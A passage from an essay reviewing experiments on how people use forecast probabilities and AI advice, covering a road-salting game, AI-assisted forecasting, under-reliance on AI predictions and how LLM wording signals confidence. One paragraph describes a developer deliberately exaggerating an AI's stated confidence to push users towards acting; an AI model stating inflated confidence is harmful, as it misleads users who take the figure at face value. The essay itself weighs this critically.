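| With percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| With frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

Players who saw percentages or frequencies made better decisions, and they clearly didn't round the chance of freezing to a yes or no at 50%. They salted on 77% of the nights when the chance was above the 17% threshold and 16% of the nights when it was below. The chance of freezing was never above 51%, so a player who salted only when freezing was more likely than not would hardly ever have salted. On the nights with smaller errors, penalties would have cost that player almost $1,500 a night.

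Players who saw the chance of freezing, as a percentage or a frequency, set their threshold for salting too high. Among those who described their threshold, the average was 31% for players who saw percentages and 27 days in 100 for players who saw frequencies. Only two of the 155 players in these groups mentioned comparing the cost of salt with the penalty. When the chance of freezing was 17–23%, the percentage group failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for players who saw only the temperature. The percentage group made up for this by wasting less salt on safer nights. Even so, on the nights with smaller errors, its decisions cost an average of $1,015, slightly more than salting every night.

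Larger errors reduced trust in every group. Players who saw percentages or frequencies trusted the forecasts more overall than players who saw only temperatures, but their trust didn't fall significantly less. However, the larger errors harmed their decisions less. One likely reason is that the stated chance of freezing rose with the errors, from an average of 25% to 36%, while the predicted temperatures stayed the same. Players who saw only temperatures had to learn about the extra risk from the penalties.

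Except for the players' own descriptions of their thresholds, all these results come from the 150 students who first saw the forecasts with smaller errors. Among the other 134, the form of the forecast made no significant difference to decisions or trust. When these students later saw the better forecasts, they gave them a trust rating of 2.36, compared with 2.86 from students who saw them first. The way forecasts are displayed may therefore do little to help a forecaster who has already lost people's trust.

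The recommendations helped little even when LeClerc explained them. In a second experiment, some players read how the 17% threshold follows from the costs, and others read why the advice pays off in the long run. Neither explanation significantly improved average decisions or trust. The advice was sound but often looked wrong. In one set of 60 nights, it recommended salting 42 times, and the temperature stayed above freezing on 25 of those nights. Players followed it for an average of three nights before giving up.

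### Forecasting with a good or a biased AI assistant

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) varied the quality of the help instead. In November 2023 they asked 991 people to forecast six quantities, including the dollar's exchange rate against the ruble and the number of commercial flights on a given day. One group could consult a GPT-4 Turbo model instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Three people drawn from the ten most accurate won $100 each.

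Average error was 24% lower than the control group's in the group with the good assistant and 28% lower in the group with the biased assistant. The difference between the two assistants was not significant. When the researchers left out a question about Bitcoin's computing power, the reductions became 41% and 29%, and the good assistant was significantly better than the biased one. They decided on that comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence.

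People evidently didn't just copy the assistants' numbers. When asked the questions directly, the biased assistant gave a worse forecast than the good one every time, and its errors ranged from 13% to 471%. On commercial flights, its answer was 46% too high and the good assistant's was 4% too low. But the people who used the biased assistant had the smaller average error on that question. They may have benefited from its reasoning or ignored its number. Because the control group had a weaker model, the experiment also can't separate the benefit of receiving forecasts from that of talking to a more capable assistant. It doesn't show whether people can use calibrated probabilities either, because every question was about a quantity.

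### People give too little weight to good advice

More recent experiments measure reliance directly. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI system then said either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. Participants earned bonuses based on a proper score.

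The AI's predictions were right 76% of the time. Participants' own answers were on the correct side of 50% in 62% of cases before the advice and 66% after it, so they gained less than a third of what they could have gained by always following the AI. On average, they moved their probabilities only seven percentage points towards the advice, but they moved much further when it contradicted a confident belief. When the AI predicted "over", participants who had given a chance of 10% or less raised it from an average of 2.5% to 32%.

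About half of the participants learned how accurate the AI was, including that it labeled 83% of the people over 21 and 30% of those under 21 as "over". If the AI's errors were unrelated to a participant's own, someone who started at 45% should have moved to 69% after learning that the AI's answer was "over". Participants who started between 40% and 50% moved up by only about eight points. The errors probably were related, because both judgments came from the same photograph, but that doesn't justify participants ending up less accurate than the AI. Participants who knew the AI's accuracy moved about as far as those who didn't.

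The AI had computed a probability for every face, and the researchers reduced each probability to a direction. The experiment therefore shows how little people relied on directional advice, but not whether they would have done better with the probabilities.

People also tend to move only part of the way toward numerical advice. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants gave a weight of 0.55 to one AI source and 0.65 to another, with wide margins of error. At a weight of 0.55, someone who first forecasts 100 and then sees an AI forecast of 120 settles on 111.

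Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found the same under-reaction to AI predictions in a fact-checking task. People under-reacted mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment, and less because they distrusted the AI. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. Relying more on AI isn't always an improvement, though. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice makes people less likely to withhold judgment, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy.

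The benefit of AI help also varies from person to person. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) found that people who had low ability and knew it benefited most. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study on Polymarket questions in which the benefit depended on the person.

If people under-react to honest probabilities, a developer could exaggerate them. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) describes adjusting an AI's stated confidence this way to improve people's final decisions. Suppose a user starts at 50%, moves halfway towards the AI's forecast, and acts if her new estimate is above 70%. An honest forecast of 80% takes her to 65%, so she doesn't act, while a forecast of 95% takes her to 72.5%, so she does. But the 95% forecast would mislead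 someone who takes it at face value and acts only above 90%. The developer would need to know how each user reacts, and would still need the honest 80% to work out how far to exaggerate.

### What readers infer from the wording

Chatbots often answer without giving a probability, so readers have to guess how sure the model is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's guesses with the probabilities that models internally assigned to their own answers. The 301 participants read the models' answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was right.

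The models' internal probabilities ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 75–78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did so 59–60% of the time, slightly better than guessing. Readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then had the models write versions that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". In the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they usually lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled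 it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Participants could not look up the answer or ask an expert, which would have made a warning that an answer was doubtful more useful.

Small changes in how an AI's uncertainty is displayed can have unexpected effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often. Showing a single confidence level for the whole answer didn't increase agreement, but made people less sure of their own answers. Marking uncertainty about the links between parts of an answer made people check less for themselves, although one might expect a warning about uncertainty to make them check more.

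### Should the score round if people do?

Many decisions are yes-or-no, so one could argue that only the direction of a forecast matters. A user who treats 10% and 30% the same gains nothing from a forecaster who can distinguish them. This is a serious objection to judging a forecast by what an ideal user could do with it.

But the argument supports directional accuracy only if people round forecasts at 50%, and the road-salting players acted at much lower probabilities. Directional accuracy would treat nearly all their forecasts as "no freeze". A better score for these users would set its threshold at the probability where they act and count what their mistakes cost.

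People can still lose the benefit of a good forecast by choosing the wrong threshold. If the shopkeeper in the storm example waits to act until the chance of a storm is above 31%, the average salting player's threshold, instead of 10%, she saves none of the 400 that the probabilities could have saved her.

A forecasting system could instead keep the calibrated probability, ask for the user's costs and tell her when to act. LeClerc tested something similar with 354 students in a version of the salting game with a $5,000 penalty, which made the threshold 20%. Some players saw only a recommendation based on that threshold, and their decisions cost an average of $1,050 a night. Players who also saw the chance of freezing followed the advice more often, and their decisions cost an average of $991. Perfect use of the probabilities would have cost $920. Raising the threshold for the advice to 30%,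 to reduce false alarms, made no significant difference to players who saw only the recommendation.

Showing the probability also helps when the system has the wrong threshold. Another group was advised to salt only if the chance of freezing was at least 40%. Following that advice strictly would have cost $1,138 a night, but players who also saw the probability averaged $997. LeClerc didn't include a group that saw probabilities without advice, so it isn't clear how much the advice added.

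*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes replacing the exact probability with a few bands, with thresholds chosen to counteract people's biases. For the shopkeeper, a band from 10% to 30% could be labelled "protect". This is still coarsening, which Aitken and colleagues advise against for farmers with different needs, but the threshold needn't be 50%. The developer needs good probabilities to assign cases to bands. Another option is to let the system act for the user. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the best policy in their fact-checking task automates decisions when the AI is confident. This prevents users from under-reacting to those forecasts, but it also leaves nobody to correct an overconfident one.

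### Games and real decisions

The salting game may have encouraged risky decisions. In the 120-night version, LeClerc paid players $1 for every $1,000 they had left above what they would have kept by salting every night. The safest strategy therefore earned no cash, and players who fell below that amount lost none of their own money. This could explain part of their reluctance to salt at 20%. A farmer who bears the loss of a crop may be much more cautious, and so may a road manager whose decision could lead to deaths.

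The players also knew the exact costs, saw the result after every decision and made 120 decisions in one sitting. A farmer who plants once a year would need decades to see as many outcomes, and prices and the forecasting system would keep changing during that time. Kovach and colleagues' participants typically spent about seven seconds on a face and could earn a bonus of at most $6. People may study a forecast much more carefully when their savings depend on it, or they may hire an adviser and never see the probability.

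Students also aren't typical users. In *Understanding clinical and non-clinical decisions under uncertainty*, medical students and doctors made better decisions in a salting task than people without medical training, with average costs of $1,022 and $1,061 respectively. Repeated use could teach people to choose better thresholds, or a few false alarms could make them stop using the forecasts before they learn. An hour-long experiment can't show which will happen over ten winters.
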